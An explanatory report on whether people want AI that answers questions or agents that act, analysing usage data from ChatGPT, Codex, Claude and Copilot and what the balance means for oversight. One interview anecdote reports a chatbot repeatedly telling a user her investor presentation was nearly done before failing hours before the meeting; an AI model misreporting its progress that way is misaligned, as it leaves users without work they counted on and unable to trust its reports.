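# Demand for AI that answers questions compared with AI that acts, and what it means for safety work

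## What is compared and how it is counted

People use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad ways. They ask for answers and act on them themselves, or they give the system a task to carry out. For example, a traveller who has to be in Lisbon on Friday can ask a chatbot which flight to take and then book it on the airline's site. The same traveller can instead tell a system with access to a browser and a payment card to book the flight. Both approaches meet the same need, but when the system does the booking, there may be no one to notice a wrong date before the payment goes through.

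In passive question answering, the system returns information, advice or text, and the person takes any action that follows. An agentic system, or agent, uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited human input, for example by editing files, running programs or using websites. Delegation means handing a whole task to an AI system and judging the result, instead of asking for help with each step. It spares the user the steps, but the user still needs time and skill to check whether the result is right.

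Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reviews the competing usages and adopts a minimal one, under which an agent needs no tools. The legal article *The Law of Stop* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, which requires direct access to code, file systems, browsers or outside services, so that the system takes an action instead of describing it. Marketing departments use the word even more loosely. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviews 102 commercial products sold as agents and sorts their advertised uses into orchestration, creation and "insight", the last of which could include a good chatbot answer.

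### From plain chat to always-on agents

Many real products fall between the two definitions. In plain chat, the model responds from its training and from what the user has typed. Chat with web search first fetches some pages and summarises them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, leaves out search-equipped chat because it mainly retrieves and summarises. To be included, a system must run with little oversight, break a high-level goal into parts (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks of different kinds. Write access is the condition that matters most for products close to question answering. A research assistant such as Google's Deep Research may run many searches before it returns a report, which is multi-step work, but it need not change anything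 outside the conversation.

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read and edit files, run commands and test the outcome. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts the dividing line between chat assistants and agents here. A chat assistant with memory and tools still works mostly by request and response, while a coding agent works through a whole task in one episode. Workplace agents, which firms build with products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, run steps inside business software. Microsoft 365 Copilot also sits inside office software, but that alone doesn't make it an agent. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that people bring tasks and information needs to its chat and mostly get advice and explanation back. Always-on personal agents such as OpenClaw go furthest, since they keep their state between sessions and can act without approval for each step.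 *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for such systems, rates OpenClaw as reaching at most the fourth of five autonomy levels, where the agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish.

A developer can also move a product along this scale by changing its design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency, which is what a system's tools let it do, from autonomy, which is how far its developers designed it to run without the user. A program that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An assistant with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it stops for feedback. The paper's five levels of autonomy are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

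To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools and the request fixed. At each level, the user wants information to help them understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the system suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan the system drafted and splits the work with it. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and can pause the run, but the system does the work and the user cannot take over.

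### What the user wants and who carries out the steps

Discussions of AI use often conflate two distinctions. The first is whether the user wants information or a finished product. The second is who carries out the steps, such as searching, filling in forms and sending. The two vary independently, as a traveller's dealings with an airline show.

| | The user carries out the steps | The system carries out the steps |
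|---|---|---|
| **The user wants information** | The traveller finds three flights and asks which leaves enough time for a connection | The system searches the airlines' sites and returns a shortlist with prices |
| **The user wants a finished product** | The system drafts an email asking for a refund; the traveller corrects it and sends it | The system fills in the airline's refund form and submits it |

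The best-known usage statistics follow the rows of this table. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its consumer product, sorts messages into three classes. Asking means seeking information or advice, doing means requesting an output or the performance of a task, and expressing means voicing feelings or views without wanting either. The classifier's instructions list drafting an email and rewriting one more formally as examples of doing. The refund email in the lower left cell therefore counts as doing, the same as the submitted form beside it. By the definitions above, the email is passive question answering, since the system returned text and left the person to send it. The 40% of messages classed as doing is therefore not an estimate of the demand for agents. Nor is the finding in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* that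 doing is more than twice as likely at work as outside it, because the examples there are editing, coding and analysis.

Anthropic uses a different pair of classes, automation and augmentation, which is closer to the columns. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) defines automation as conversations in which the user gives a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth, or in which the user supplies feedback along the way. Augmentation covers learning, working through a task together and asking for comments on one's own work. These classes capture how involved the user stays during the exchange, but not what happens afterwards. For example, someone who pastes in a paragraph and gets a translation back in one go has automated the task in Anthropic's sense, but still has to do something with the translation.

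In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft compared what users were trying to accomplish with what the system did to help. They took Bing Copilot conversations from 2024 and matched the user's goal and the system's actions separately to a standard list of 332 work activities. In 40% of conversations, the two sides had no activity in common. For instance, if a user wants to repair a tap, the goal is repairing but the chatbot's activity is explaining. Providing, explaining, teaching and assisting were the most common activities on the system's side. The system therefore often contributes an answer even when the user is trying to get a piece of work done.

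### Why tool calls are an imperfect marker

Tool calls give a rough indication of whether a system is answering or acting, since one that only answers would seem to need no tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and university economists of Codex usage, reports that 60.3% of turns in Codex and 21.9% in ChatGPT called at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026. (A turn is a user's message together with what the system does in response.) The gap is in the expected direction, but about two in five turns in the agent product called no tool, and more than a fifth of turns in the chat product did. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy, because some calls serve a simple conversational exchange and some agentic work needs few calls. A turn with a single web lookup also counts the same as one in which the agent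 edits files for an hour.

A tool call may also change nothing outside the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classifies 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects agents to outside data and programs. It divides them into perception tools, which read data (for example, by searching for concert tickets), reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the model (for example, by sending cryptocurrency). Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This makes a tool call stronger evidence of action than it was at the start of the period, although Stein could not observe whether anyone's agent called the tools after they were downloaded.

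### The units of demand

Suppose these boundaries were settled. The balance between answers and agents would still depend on what one adds up.

**Active users** are accounts that used a product at least once in a given period. Chatterji and colleagues note that this count is somewhat higher than the number of people, because one person may have two accounts or use two devices without logging in. The larger problem for this comparison is that the count understates the use of agents, because it gives equal weight to a person who asks one question a week and a person who keeps several agents running all day. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of individual users' output tokens.

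**Messages** give more weight to heavy users, but also to products that work through conversation. Producing a blog post in Claude's chat or Cowork products typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), whereas the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A message count would record about 13 times as much demand in the first case for a similar article.

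Gaps in coverage add to the distortion. The message data in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. When a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, their messages drop out of the data, so the share of asking can rise even if nobody asks more. Something similar may already have happened. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming had moved to coding agents and to the API, which firms use to call a model from their own software.

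**Tokens** are the units of text that models read and write and that providers bill for; one is roughly three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, track the volume of machine work, so they capture long agent runs that counts of users and messages leave out. For the same reason, they overstate demand for agents if demand means how much people want something. In Anthropic's June 2026 data on work conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth of the tokens of the median conversation, and building an app used more than three times the median, so one app counts as much as fifteen explanations or more. Anthropic also finds that token use rises with the wages of the occupation concerned, which suggests a loose link to value. Pharmacists, for example, earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use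 about a twentieth as many tokens. Totals that include input text give agents even more weight, because agents reread files and their own earlier steps. Providers bill this repeated input, called cached tokens, at a large discount, so a raw total also exaggerates what customers pay for.

Token shares can be calculated in two ways, and the results can differ enormously. The pooled share is a product's part of all tokens added together, which shows where the computing goes. The average-user share is the mean of each person's own share, which shows how a typical person works. If nine people only chat and receive 1,000 tokens each, while a tenth uses only an agent and receives 91,000, the agent's pooled share is 91% and its average-user share is 10%.

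**Revenue**, unlike the counts above, shows what people and firms will pay for. It understates the demand for answers because it leaves out free use of chatbots, which is vast. It is also hard to divide between answering and acting, because an individual OpenAI plan can cover both ChatGPT and Codex, and one monthly payment doesn't show which of them the customer was buying. Where firms pay by the token through the API, revenue is weighted towards long agent runs, just as token counts are.

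**Survey answers** measure stated preference, which is what people say they want or do, rather than revealed preference, which is what they use and pay for. Only surveys can show that people want something nobody sells yet, or are reluctant to use something already available. But Chatterji and colleagues cite evidence of bias in people's reports of their own AI use, and Stein notes that user surveys often don't distinguish chatbots from agents. For example, someone who reports using "AI" for travel may have asked it about flights or had it book one.

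### How classifiers label conversations

Figures on asking and doing come from language models that label users' conversations. Researchers use models for this to protect privacy and handle the volume. In the OpenAI study, one model removes names and other personal details. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then labels each message using a prompt that defines the categories and up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, with every message cut to 5,000 characters. The researchers work only with the labels. The earlier messages are necessary because a user may type only "10 more", which is unclear without the preceding request for things to do with teenagers.

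Chatterji and colleagues checked the model's labels on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to share them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For asking, doing and expressing, kappa was 0.60 between pairs of human annotators and 0.74 between the model and the label most humans chose. Most of the confusion was between asking and doing, and the model leaned towards doing, so the true share of asking is, if anything, higher than the published share. The test may overstate the model's agreement with humans, because the annotators saw a one-sentence summary of the user's intent written by a language model.

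Outside researchers can also run the classifier on chats that users donate. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (a separate study with the same main title), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) ran OpenAI's classifier on the full chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of asking declined modestly and the share of doing did not grow, while expressing rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. The volunteers came from a crowd-work platform, so these trends describe them and not the populations of the four countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also point out that OpenAI makes both the classifier and the product it measures.

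Some errors come from the categories themselves. A conversation can begin with a question about tenancy law and end with a letter to the landlord, but a scheme with one label per conversation can record only one of them, a limit that *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) acknowledges. When *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sorted conversations by the part of life they served, giving the classifier a summary of the user's other conversations substantially improved its labels. Definitions can also mislead readers who see only the headline number. Anthropic's newer classifier found that 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produce an "artifact", but explanations count as artifacts and are the most common kind, so the figure does not measure demand for finished products.

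Labels for what a user wanted are much more reliable than labels for whether the user got it. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether the task was completed in each of 300 conversations, and they agreed on 62%, a kappa of 0.25. They disagreed mostly over exchanges with no real task, such as a greeting. Chatterji and colleagues' classifier for interaction quality reached a kappa of 0.14 against human labels. Usage data can therefore support fairly firm statements about how often people request answers or products, but only weak ones about how well either request turns out.

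### Why the balance matters for safety

Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot usually causes harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. Stein similarly points out that a misaligned system with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot itself act. Oversight means the ways in which people watch, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do. A person who has to carry out each step already provides some oversight, but when the system carries out the steps, someone has to build oversight in. If most people mainly want answers, research on accuracy and honesty would cover most of what they do with AI systems, and developers might meet much of the demand with tool AI, which is built to inform or advise and not to pursue goals by acting. An oracle is a tool AI that only answers questions. If demand is moving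 to delegation, a developer that declines to build agents gives up a growing market, and safety researchers need ways to supervise long runs of actions that no user follows step by step.

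## What individuals use chatbots for and what they say they want

Most public evidence on what individuals want from AI comes from ChatGPT, because it has far more users than its rivals and OpenAI publishes data on their messages. Those data show that people ask questions more often than they request finished work, at least outside their jobs. In surveys, however, many workers say they would gladly hand the tedious parts of their jobs to AI.

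### The 2025 baseline

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of model training, and anyone not logged in. Of the sampled messages, 49% were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing.

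At work the order was reversed, with 56% of messages classed as doing, 35% as asking and 9% as expressing. Many of the doing messages were requests for writing, which made up more than a third of all work messages. Across the whole sample, about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, summarise or translate text the user had supplied.

Asking made up 47% of work messages to ChatGPT from people in computer-related occupations, compared with 32% from people in non-professional jobs, which cover clerical, service and manual work. The gap is smaller but remains when the researchers adjust for age, education and other characteristics. They infer that ChatGPT probably improves people's work by supporting their decisions, and that this matters most in knowledge-intensive jobs, although the message data don't measure whether the decisions got any better.

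Asking also grew faster than doing. In July 2024 each made up about 46% of messages. By late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%, while expressing had risen from just under 8% to 13.8%. But total use grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day over roughly the same year, so the number of doing messages still grew more than fourfold, and the number of asking messages grew about 6.5-fold.

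Programmers leaving for other tools can explain only part of the fall in the share of use that was "doing". At work, technical help was split equally between "asking" and "doing", so its seven-point decline accounts for perhaps three or four of the eleven points that "doing" lost. Writing fell by twelve points. New users don't explain the accompanying shift towards private use, since Chatterji and colleagues found much the same shift among people who had joined by mid-2024.

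Users also seemed happier with answers. A model rated satisfaction from the user's next message, and asking messages were substantially more likely to get a good rating than doing or expressing messages. By topic, self-expression had more than seven good interactions for each bad one, technical help had 2.7, and images and other media had 1.7. Direct feedback from users also favoured asking. Chatbots may be better at answering than at producing things, but faults in what they produce are also easier to see. A user notices at once that a picture has the wrong number of people in it, but may miss a wrong date in a fluent explanation and thank the chatbot. The classifier also agreed poorly with human judges, as noted above, so this is weak evidence that answers serve people better.

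### Has use moved from asking to doing?

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to September 2026. It applies the 2025 classifiers to a million consumer messages a month and adds a little random noise to protect privacy. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyses the data files, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* adds the figures for information seeking. The last column of the table below shows the class each topic leaned towards in the 2025 study.

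| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Leaned towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | Doing |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% | Asking |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% | Asking |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | Both |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | Doing |
| Everything else, including self-expression | 7.6% | 16.9% | Expressing, in large part |

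The combined share of messages in the two topics that lean towards asking rose from 42.8% to 48.3%. Image-making is the clearest case of growing demand for a product, but its share grew only about half as much as writing's fell. These figures don't show how the mix of asking and doing changed within each topic. Practical guidance, for example, includes both requests for advice on recovering from an injury, which count as asking, and requests for a printable recovery plan, which count as doing.

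The title of OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) implies a change in the other direction. Its evidence is the comparison mentioned earlier, that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares two settings and gives no earlier figure for either. The announcement also reports that asking is still the largest class outside work, where most consumer messages now come from. OpenAI has published monthly shares of the three classes since its first Signals release, separately for work and other messages, but the August announcement does not use them to show a trend.

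Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. If people ask ChatGPT to produce things mainly at work, this decline is a reason to expect such requests to make up a smaller share of overall use, unless they become more common within both work and private use.

For a rough estimate, suppose doing is half as common outside work as at work, which slightly favors the headline. Work accounts for 32.2% of messages, so the overall share of doing would be about two-thirds of its share at work. To return to its July 2024 level of 46% of all messages, doing would have to make up about 70% of work messages, compared with 56% in the 2025 study. If the work figure is still 56%, doing is now at most 37% of all messages. That would allow for a small rise from 34.6% in June 2025, but not a general move from asking to doing.

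The calculation is only approximate, partly because the 2025 study and Signals give different figures. The study put information seeking at 24% of use in mid-2025, while Signals puts it at 18.3% for June of that year. Search Engine Journal found no explanation from OpenAI. Sampling may be part of the reason, since the study took one message per conversation, which gives more weight to short exchanges such as a quick lookup. Combining the two sources can also reverse a trend. Within Signals, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 48.4% at the start of the series to 67.8% in September 2026, but comparing that last figure with the study's 73% for June 2025 would suggest that the share had fallen.

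Even at work, some of the growth is in advice. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions account for 21.6% of US work requests on consumer plans. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. The evidence on plain lookups at work is mixed. Worldwide, information seeking stayed between 10.7% and 12.1% of work messages until July 2026, then rose to 15.2% by September. But in a separate classification by work activity, "getting information" fell from 11.6% to 9.9% of US work messages between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The two-month rise in information seeking could easily be seasonal, so the rise in advice is better supported.

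### The scale of question answering

People now ask ChatGPT a very large number of questions, whatever the exact share of its use. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly active users in two months. It had 700 million in July 2025. Fry also said that ChatGPT gets roughly a fifth as many search-like queries as Google.

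Fry used "search-like queries" to mean anything a person would once have taken to a search engine, such as looking up a place or asking about money or health. That definition probably leaves out a good deal of asking, including much tutoring and talking through a decision. The ratio also depends on how OpenAI counts follow-up questions, since one conversation can contain twenty prompts where a Google user might have typed two or three searches. Because of these uncertainties, and because OpenAI benefits from the comparison it supplied, the ratio is best read as an order of magnitude.

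People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can only go up. Neither figure shows whether the new tasks were questions or requests for products.

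These data leave out business accounts and Codex. Including business accounts would probably raise the share of "doing" messages, since work messages on consumer plans already lean that way, and including Codex would raise it further. The data describe ordinary individuals in a chat window well, and these users increasingly pay little or nothing. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the free plan and 57.6% on the cheaper Go plan were unrelated to work (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

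### Workplace chat at Microsoft

Work accounts for 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat. *AI in the Enterprise* classified 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. Almost 60% were for seeking information or refining existing content. Editing text alone made up nearly a quarter of all use, while generating new content, programming and analysis together made up about 20%.

The trend at Microsoft differs from the one in ChatGPT. Across more than five million prompts between June and September 2025, the study found a 5% drop in the share seeking information, and it suggests that users may be moving away from treating chat as a search engine. It also notes that the number of these prompts need not have fallen, because other uses, mostly content and communication, may have grown faster. This is a shift from asking for information towards asking the AI to produce something,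 but the person still carries out the next step.

The sample covers only the chat product and excludes schools and customers whose data must stay in the European Union. It leaves out Copilot use inside documents and email threads, where requests for finished output are presumably more common, so it understates how much Microsoft's customers use AI to produce things. Even so, writing is still the main work use of Copilot Chat, as it is of ChatGPT, and much of that writing is editing text the user has supplied.

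### What people say they want

Surveys of workers show more interest in delegating tasks to AI than the chat data do. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them if it could do the whole task. They were in favour for 46% of the tasks, even after considering that they might lose their jobs and work they enjoyed. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

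Workers who wanted a task automated could still want to be involved in it. When the same workers chose how much human involvement they would like, an equal partnership between person and system was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. The survey covered only tasks that people do on a computer, so it leaves out most of the work of nurses, builders and drivers. Workers also answered questions about a system that works, and someone who would happily hand over invoices to a perfect assistant may keep doing them by hand if the real one gets one in thirty wrong.

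In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users a more open question: "what do you hope an economy shaped by AI looks like in ten years?" A classifier sorted the free-text replies into themes. Over half the respondents hoped for collaboration, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. About a third wanted the economic gains to be widely shared.

Since each of the top two themes appears in more than half the replies, some people must have expressed both. The two are compatible, since people may want help with the interesting work and relief from the rest. The collaboration theme was also broad, and included people who hoped their careers would still matter or that new industries would create jobs. What people hope the economy will look like in ten years is also poor evidence of which product they would choose today. Still, the replies suggest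 that most users would not recognise a choice between answers and agents. An accountant, for example, may want advice on a difficult judgement and an agent to handle expense claims.

The respondents were far from typical. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, dropped those with fewer than five recent sessions and ended up with about 9,700. Around 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and another 23% were managers. Only 12% were women, who delegated whole tasks less often than men in similar occupations. The automated share of their sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower. A sample with more women, more occasional users and more people in manual jobs would probably show less enthusiasm for delegation.

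Respondents who delegated most were also the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and other working conditions over the next year. They may be optimistic because delegation has served them well, or they may have delegated because they were already enthusiastic about AI. The association changed little after controlling for how long someone had used Claude, but length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm. Heavy delegators reported learning as much as everyone else, although people are not good judges of whether their own skills are fading.

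The gap between what people say they want from AI and how they use it is clearest for routine work. Workers say they want to be rid of this work, but chat users mostly bring questions, decisions and text. Shao and colleagues compared workers' answers with data on Claude and found that the occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only a small part of its use. Anthropic found that people report AI could do a larger share of their work than its usage data show it doing. Neither finding proves that people exaggerate their wishes, because a chatbot that can only return text cannot clear a backlog of claims forms, and in early 2025 few clerks had access to anything else. Use of a chat product shows what people want from chat, but it is weaker evidence of what they want from products they have never been offered.

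About half of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans summarised in Social Media Today's *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US*. The other half don't appear in usage data. Most users turn to chatbots for search, and only 24% of people create images or videos with them. These uses all produce content rather than actions, so they don't show how many people would let an AI system buy a fridge, book a hotel or send a message in their name. Enthusiasm for automating paperwork at someone else's firm is not a good guide either, because users risk their own money and reputation when AI acts for them.

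Interviews give some idea of why people value advice in its own right. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. The most common experience was feeling more capable. One man fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part from a photo, and a mother learned enough about autism services to judge whether her son's clinicians were any good. Both were pleased to have done the important part themselves.

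That feeling also made people forgiving. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she weighed that one failure against everything else she felt it had done for her. The sample includes only people who had already made chatbots part of their daily lives, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after such an experience. Several participants also worried about relying on the technology too much. One American, who was glad of the help with data analysis, said he had caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and made himself do it in his head.

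## Chat and agent products of the same company compared

OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Codex, often under one subscription. How its customers divide their use between the two is therefore better evidence than chat data alone of what people choose when an agent is readily available. Johnston and colleagues made this comparison in June 2026 for three groups of users.

### The three groups and the researchers' ties

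Individual users have personal accounts on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and organisational users have Business or Enterprise accounts. The third group is OpenAI's workforce, which has no usage limits, knows the models well and shares tips on using them. For each group, the researchers measured how many active users had used Codex at least once in the preceding 28 days, and how output tokens were split between Codex and ChatGPT. Language models labelled the kind of work.

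All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania took part as paid contractors, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was one of the paper's reviewers. These ties give little reason to doubt simple counts of users and tokens, but they matter more for what the paper emphasises. For example, it reports Codex's share of tokens but not the absolute level of ChatGPT use, so it is hard to tell whether people chat less once they have an agent.

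### A few users, many of the tokens

The first two columns of figures below come from Johnston and colleagues, and the last follows from them by arithmetic.

| Group | Users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex tokens per Codex user, as a multiple of the average user's chat tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% | At least 20 |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% | About 10 |
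| OpenAI workers | Nearly all | 99.8% | About 500 |

Suppose chat produces an average of one unit of text for each of 1,000 organisational users. About 173 of them also use Codex. To supply 63.3% of all output, Codex has to produce about 1,725 units, or 10 for each of its users. Among 1,000 individual users, Codex needs to produce only 198 units to reach 16.5%, but fewer than ten people use it, so it must produce at least 20 units for each of them, or 28 if adoption was 0.7%. In general, if *a* is the share of users who use Codex and *s* is its share of tokens, Codex's output per Codex user is *s*/(1 − *s*) divided by *a* times chat's output per user. This assumes that nearly everyone in the group also uses chat.

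The multiple is probably higher for individuals than for organisations partly because fewer than one individual in a hundred uses an agent, and those few are likely to be enthusiasts with a lot for it to do. In organisations, the 17% who use one also include people who tried it because their employer supplied it. The average individual also uses chat less, since a vast number are on free plans and may ask only a few short questions a week. The published figures don't separate these two effects. If less enthusiastic people take up Codex, its share of tokens should grow more slowly than its share of users.

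OpenAI's multiple of 500 has a different cause. Almost everyone there uses Codex, and so little chat use remains that the ratio of Codex use to chat use is very high.

### Engineers, lawyers and everyone else

The gap between Codex's share of all output tokens and its share of the average user's is especially wide within professions. In outside firms with good job-title data, Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined, but 26.8% of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

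Johnston and colleagues attribute the low averages mainly to the many people who don't use Codex at all. Since nobody's share can exceed 100%, at least 26.8% of engineers must use Codex, and the proportion is probably somewhat higher because many users also chat. Most engineers may not have opened Codex that month, so the 88.3% alone is not evidence that engineers have given up on ChatGPT.

The same reasoning limits how heavily the lawyers can be using Codex. At least 1.9% of them must be users, so those users each produce at most about 11 times as many tokens in Codex as the average colleague does in chat. That is well below the multiple for individual users, although adoption among lawyers may also be very low. Early adopters are therefore not always extreme users. Usage also depends on the type of work, since reviewing a contract probably takes far fewer tokens than building an app.

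In organisations, the share of active users who use Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The average engineer's Codex share quintupled in the first half of 2026, and data and analytics staff reached 15.2%. Growth was fastest among non-developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. Inside OpenAI, where more non-developers already used Codex, the number grew 12-fold.

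These multiples are so large mostly because hardly any non-developers used Codex in August 2025. Johnston and colleagues still class about two-thirds of organisational Codex users and nearly three-fifths of individual users as developers. They classify people by what they ask for rather than by their job, so a marketing manager who mostly asks Codex for scripts counts as a developer. The non-developer figures may therefore understate the spread to other professions. In a test on a small sample of employees with known jobs, the classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

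### Longer tasks and parallel agents

People also give Codex bigger jobs than they used to. A language model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For requests estimated to take at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

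This kind of measure rises when people send more requests, because each request is another chance to cross the threshold. A rough calculation suggests that the number of requests doesn't explain the whole rise. If users were all alike and the mix of short and long requests had stayed the same, sending 2.8 times as many requests would account for the rise at one hour, but would have lifted the eight-hour share only to about 6%. Even allowing for differences between users, the mix probably shifted towards larger tasks.

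The time estimates are less reliable. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers. The model can therefore distinguish simple problems from hard ones, but the test provides little evidence that it can estimate longer tasks, such as a day's work on a messy spreadsheet. OpenAI calls the thresholds directional. The figures also measure what users asked for, not whether the results were useful.

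Running several agents at once is still unusual outside OpenAI. In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of individual Codex users and 67.4% of organisational users never had two agents working at the same time, and most of the others had no more than two. At OpenAI, 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran at least five at once at some point. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that about half of Codex users run more than one task at the same time on a given day. Johnston and colleagues counted only work in separate threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds, which may explain part of the difference.

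Total running time is just as uneven. The median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Outside OpenAI, the median user still used Codex only occasionally, although running time at the 99th percentile had risen since April by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals. The share of weekly Codex users who used a "skill", a saved set of instructions for a recurring job, also rose, from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11.

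### Are OpenAI's staff a forecast or a special case?

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. Engineers had made the same change more gradually. By June, Codex accounted for more than 85% of the average OpenAI worker's output tokens, up from less than 10% the previous August, according to OpenAI.

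Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's internal use as an example of agent use with few obstacles. They note that use at OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like use at its organisational customers in June 2026, with engineers ahead of other staff. If those customers are on the same path, they are six months to a year behind. OpenAI's average engineer passed 90% by March 2026, so the average engineer elsewhere should get there around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, a steep rise from 26.8%.

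There are good reasons to expect customers to change more slowly. OpenAI's lawyers switched during a company-wide push to adopt Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. Although the paper mentions this push, The Next Web objects that the paper doesn't address whether the company encouraged its employees. The push makes the objection stronger, because nobody can tell how much of the switch would have happened without it. Staff also pay nothing for extra use and work for the company that sells the product. A customer's legal department has a budget, and may have clients who don't want an agent to access their files.

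Some of what slows other firms down is there for good reason. Johnston and colleagues argue that all three groups would use Codex in similar ways if only the model's ability mattered, so the large differences must come from things like access to files, managers' expectations and how work is reviewed. Firms can provide training quickly, but a hospital or a bank has less room to loosen its rules on who may change a record, and it may be right not to.

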